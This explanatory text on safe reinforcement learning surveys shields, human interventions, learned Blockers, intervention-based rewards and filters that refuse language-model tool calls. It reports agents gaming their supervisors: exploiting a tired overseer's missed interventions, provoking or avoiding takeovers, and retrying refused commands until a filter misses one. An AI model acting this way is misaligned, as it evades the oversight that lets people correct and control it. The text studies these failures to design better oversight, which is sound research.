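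Waiting at the boundary isn't always a mistake. In a second grid, a closed gate opened at the third time step. The agent with the simple shield waited at the gate and finished in the shortest possible time, while an agent that had retrained with the gate shut took a detour. If the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later, the detour would have been better.

How much a shield added after training reduces task success also depends on how it intervenes. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) adds a shield to robot policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations. The robots completed about 80% of their tasks with or without the shield, but they spent 56% of the time in unsafe states without it and broke no safety rule with it. This shield slows the robot down but keeps it on its planned path. In simulation, its task success was 51% higher than that of a shield based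 on a control barrier function, which can push the robot off the path. This is likely because a slowed robot still passes through positions that its training covered, while a robot pushed off its path may not.

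## Human, learned and changing supervisors

Most of the supervisors so far have followed a fixed rule, but people get tired. Suppose the bridge supervisor misses one run in ten at the start of a shift and six in ten by the end. To a learner that records its own choices, "run" is worth 1.9 early in the shift and

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 1 = 6.4$$

late in the shift, more than the 6 for walking. If the agent can't tell the two halves of the shift apart, it values running at the average, 4.15, and always walks. If its observations include a clock, it learns to run in the second half.

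### A person who trains a replacement

Even an alert person can't watch an agent through millions of steps. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could learn to take over. A person first watches every step and blocks catastrophic actions. A safe action replaces each blocked one, and the agent receives a penalty, instead of the usual reward, for the action it chose. The computer stores each state and the agent's choice, labelled as blocked or allowed. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to predict these labels and permanently replaces the person.

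They tried this on three Atari games, each with its own catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person can prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. The person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then supervised at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

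In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, an early Blocker failed late in training because the agent reached situations unlike those in the human's examples. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without supervision. Mistakes in the labels therefore seem to have caused much of the failure.

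The penalty alone was not enough. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalty but were free to carry out the action. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never pay, yet the agent never completely stopped causing them. To find out why, they measured how often a trained and supervised Pong agent still attempted one:

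| Attempts per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent samples its actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Always taking the most probable action solved the problem only once learning stopped, so random sampling was not the main cause. The probability of a catastrophic action kept swinging between about one in a billion and 0.3, which suggests the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues describe. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need the supervisor even after it has learned to behave well.

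### How long a person has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

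Supervision took so little time only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that was already this careful would have taken a person 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the researchers estimate at least a year. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them.

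### The override as the reward

The Atari agents also learned from a game score, but *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removes the task reward. The agent receives −1 for the step before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. The person can then take control for a few steps, and an off-policy algorithm learns from all the data, including the person's actions.

In interactive imitation learning, the usual alternative, the agent copies the person's corrections. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that imitates the driver learns to slam on the brakes, whereas one that minimises interventions can learn to avoid the situation. People can often recognise a mistake that they could not correct well.

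This learner minimises the discounted number of interventions, so what it learns depends on when the person steps in. The table shows the expected number of interventions for each plan on the bridge, without discounting. To keep the sums simple, we assume that an intervention counts against the agent but doesn't change what happens next. "Bad" choices are any except going to the bridge and walking.

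| What the person intervenes on | Bridge, run | Bridge, walk | Bridge, turn back | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of runs | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of runs and 30% of walks | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% of bad choices and 5% of good ones | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.95 |
| half of all steps, at random | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

A person who only prevents danger gives the agent no reason to cross the bridge, and one who stops too many walkers makes it avoid walking. Occasional mistakes do little harm if interventions are much more common after bad choices. If interventions are completely random, every step has the same expected penalty, so the agent prefers the shortest episode.

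Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts. Each expert acted using a policy and judged the agent using a separate value function. The expert intervened with a probability of about 95% when the value function rated its action above the agent's by more than a margin $\delta$, and about 5% otherwise. The next table shows the results for the weakest experts. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. HG-DAgger is an imitation method.

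| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, informed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The agents far outperformed experts who judged well but acted badly. They did worse when the value function behind the interventions was less accurate. The hopper scored 75 with random interventions. The timing of those interventions can't explain the score, so the expert's actions and the initial data may have helped. Scores with random interventions also varied widely between runs.

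In a test with a human operator, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with 100% success after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds of training. This suggests that the timing of human interventions can be informative enough to learn from, at least when the operator is attentive and the task is short.

The method also has a theoretical guarantee. Let $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ be the policy behind the person's judgement and $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ the one behind their actions. The learned policy $\tilde\pi$ then satisfies

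$$V^{*} - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\left\{V^{*} - V^{\pi^{\text{ref}}},\; V^{*} - V^{\pi^{\text{exp}}}\right\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how often $\tilde\pi$ differs from those two policies. For imitation, the bound contains only the gap for $\pi^{\text{exp}}$, so poor corrections weaken it even if the person's judgement is excellent. A person who intervenes only after large mistakes has a large $\delta$, which weakens both bounds. With $\delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is 5.

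Luo and colleagues conclude that their method is at least as good as imitation because its upper bound on the loss is never larger. But a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the loss itself is smaller. The proof also assumes that the person would not intervene against either policy, which rules out many kinds of inconsistency.

### Learning from takeovers in driving

A takeover also shows what the person would have done. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, use both pieces of information to train a simulated car without a task reward. Whenever the driver takes over, the algorithm raises its value estimate for the driver's action and lowers the estimate for the action the agent had chosen. It also charges the agent a cost at the start of each takeover,

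$$C = 1 - \cos(a_n, a_h)$$

where $a_n$ is the agent's action and $a_h$ the driver's. The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite.

After 30,000 training steps, or about 50 minutes, the car reached its destination in 83% of test drives without a driver. The driver had been in control for just over a quarter of those steps. An ordinary learner, rewarded for driving well and penalised for collisions, reached 82% but needed a million steps and had about 2,800 safety violations in training, compared with 30 for the car trained with a driver.

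Changing the cost completely changed what the agent learned:

| Cost of a takeover | Test success | Behaviour without the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on disagreement with the driver | 83% | usually reached the destination |
| Always 1 | 0% | stayed at the starting point |
| None | 0% | drove straight towards the edge of the road |

With no penalty for takeovers, the agent provoked them because it gained from the high values of the driver's actions. Li and colleagues attribute the stationary car to late takeovers. If a driver reacts late, the agent may already be steering back to safety, and a fixed penalty punishes that correction. With the cosine penalty, the agent is barely penalised if the driver is steering the same way. The experiment can't rule out that the car stopped because a parked car may need fewer takeovers, just as the agent on the bridge can avoid interventions by taking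 the bypass. Li and colleagues ran each altered version only once.

A driver who steps in too rarely also causes problems. When the driver intervened less often and kept control for longer each time, test success fell to about 40%, again in a single run. Frequent intervention has a different drawback, because drivers usually rescue the car by slowing down. The trained cars drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

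*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) explains why a simple reward for human actions fails. Suppose every step under human control earns 1. The agent can't receive a matching −1 for its overridden action, because the state that action would have led to is unknown. The agent then maximises its time under human control, which it can do by driving badly. In a preliminary experiment, agents with this reward learned nothing useful.

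Their solution is to set the values directly. During a takeover, the algorithm pushes the value of the driver's action towards 1 and that of the agent's action towards −1. It updates the remaining values in the usual way, with a reward of zero. If a driver is inconsistent, the labels average out, so an action they override as often as they demonstrate gets a value near 0. If the driver takes over too often, good actions get low values.

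This may not completely remove the attraction of takeovers. If the best action in a takeover state is worth 1, a step that leads to that state is worth $\gamma$. The agent may therefore prefer states where a person has taken over before, although once there it should copy the person instead of repeating its mistake.

### Late takeovers and falling takeover rates

Delay is a problem for imitation too. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that late corrections teach an agent to recover from large errors, but not to correct small ones early. Earlier work treated all states in a short window before a takeover as bad. Longer delays require a longer window, which includes more harmless actions, so the paper's method tries to infer which actions caused the takeover. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026)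 notes that the start of a correction is not always a good example either, because the car may still be in a bad position.

In principle, a learner that uses only the −1 signal can trace a delayed penalty back to its cause. If a mistake always leads to a takeover ten steps later, the mistake has a value of about −0.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But if the driver reacts to what the car did a second ago, the driver takes over even if the car has since corrected itself. The agent then has no incentive to correct its mistake, unless its observations include enough of the recent past to predict the driver's reaction.

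Takeovers usually become rarer during training, as they did for Li and colleagues. This could mean that the agent has improved, but it could also mean that the driver is tired and intervenes less. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that fewer interventions are not an improvement if failures increase. It recommends recording the proposed and executed actions separately, along with who was in control. Li and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by testing the car without a driver on roads that were not used in training.

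### Shields that change during training

Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic supervisor, but engineers may update it as they learn more about the environment. For a learner that records its own choices, each update changes the rewards and transitions of the filtered decision process. The usual convergence proofs assume that both are stationary, or fixed over time.

Suppose a bridge shield at first turns back both runners and walkers. The agent learns that every choice at Bridge is worth 1 and takes the bypass, which is worth 4. An update to the shield then allows walking, which is worth 6. With a step size of 0.1, the agent has to walk across the bridge about 20 times before going there looks better than the bypass. If it acts randomly 5% of the time, it goes to the bridge in one episode in 40, so this takes about 800 episodes.

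A shrinking step size slows this further. If the agent has averaged a thousand old rewards of 1 for "walk", it needs more than 1,500 new rewards of 6 before that average exceeds 4. If the supervisor's updates eventually stop, the convergence guarantee applies after the last one, provided the usual conditions still hold.

Learners that record executed actions are less sensitive to updates. Langlois and Everitt's theorem allows the rule that supplies the next action to change during training, as long as it converges. The shield affects these learners only through that rule and through which actions they can try. In this example, however, they too would have no data on walking when the update arrived.

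*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that learns alongside the agent. The designers know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The program estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Like Pranger and Könighofer's shield, this shield allows any action whose risk is low enough, by default at most 5% in the worst case over the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

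In three of five environments, the Q-learning agent's reward dropped after the shield's first update. Until then the shield had almost no data, so it classified nearly every action as too dangerous and relied on the fallback rule. The updated shield was very different, and Brorholt and colleagues write that the agent "effectively experiences a different environment". The reward recovered as the agent adapted.

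They also varied the time between updates. The table gives the final policy's average reward in the three environments where the drop occurred, with the probability of an unsafe episode in brackets. In Antlion, an ant must get around a predator; in Sinkholes, the agent looks for goals among holes; and in Gravity, it visits checkpoints near a dangerous centre of attraction.

| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
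|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Frequent updates were harmful in Antlion but gave the highest rewards in Sinkholes. The results don't isolate the effect of a changing environment, because updating more often also means building the first data-based shield from fewer episodes. That shield may force the agent onto a poor route and keep it from discovering a better one.

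For this reason, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent's random exploratory actions bypass the shield, so the shield no longer prevents every dangerous action in training. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in Antlion and Gravity. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption button has to fail occasionally for a similar reason.

Updating a shield need not lower the reward if each update only permits more actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a train that must stop before a certain point, but whose exact braking rate is unknown. Engineers prove in advance that the shield is safe for any correct bounds on the braking rate. Measurements then tighten those bounds while the train runs. At 20 metres per second, with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, the shield must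 allow 400 metres for stopping. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, it need allow only 250 metres and can let the train brake later.

Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. If every previously allowed action stays allowed, a policy that never triggered the old shield won't trigger the new one, so the update can't lower the policy's return. The learner may still be slow to discover the newly allowed actions.

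The supervisor can also be a learning agent. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a robot's policy together with an agent that decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, while a person stays available as a backup. The environment the policy faces can then change throughout training. This need not be harmful, since Zhang and colleagues' shield also kept changing and their policies still did well. But theorems about a fixed shield don't apply until the supervisor stops learning.

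### One shield for many possible environments

A designer can avoid updating a shield by making it safe for every plausible version of the environment. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample each action many times in a simulator before training begins and compute a confidence interval for every transition probability. The shield keeps the risk below a chosen limit for all probabilities inside those intervals, and it stays fixed while the agent learns.

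Suppose ten test runs across the bridge have caused no damage. A shield based on the best single estimate puts the risk of damage at zero and allows running. But if the true risk is 10%, ten runs in a row will still cause no damage 35% of the time. The interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, at 95% confidence, has an upper limit of

$$1 - 0.025^{1/N}$$

after $N$ runs without damage. This is 31% after ten runs and 3.6% after 100. If the designer accepts a risk of 5%, the robust shield blocks running until there have been 72 undamaged runs. A larger environment needs more data, because the intervals must all be correct at the same time.

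They prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit. They also bound how much the shield can reduce the return, and this bound shrinks as the intervals narrow, provided the safety calculation is accurate enough.

The experiments compared robust shields with shields based on single estimates, in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman. The robust shields met the safety limit whenever the researchers could construct them. They earned less reward when data were scarce, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to construct one. Shields based on single estimates often earned more but frequently broke the limit with small and medium samples. The safety figures are approximate because they come from 15-episode evaluations averaged over three training runs.

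A robust shield gives the learner a stationary environment, but someone has to gather the data for it first, which is easy in a simulator and potentially dangerous on a real bridge. An adaptive shield can start with less data, but its guarantees during training are weaker and the environment changes with each update.

### Refused tool calls

The same questions arise for agents built from language models, which act by writing text, including tool calls such as a command to delete a file. A person or a filter can refuse the call and return an error message, or run a safer command instead.

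If reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the text the model wrote, the recorded action is the one the model chose. The error message becomes part of the next state, and the model learns in a filtered decision process. If the training program instead stores the substitute command as though the model had written it, the update has the same bias as a policy gradient that uses the executed action's log-probability.

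As on the bridge, the model can come to rely on the filter if a refused command doesn't reduce its reward, because it can always try another. A penalty for each refusal can prevent this if it outweighs what the model gains from attempts that the filter misses.

When a filter refuses a command, a language model can read the refusal and learn a separate response to it, unlike an agent whose observations don't show the override. Good behaviour after a refusal therefore doesn't show that the model would avoid the command without the filter. To measure how refusals affect the policy, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with refusals and one without, and compare how often each proposes the forbidden command in a sandbox without a filter.
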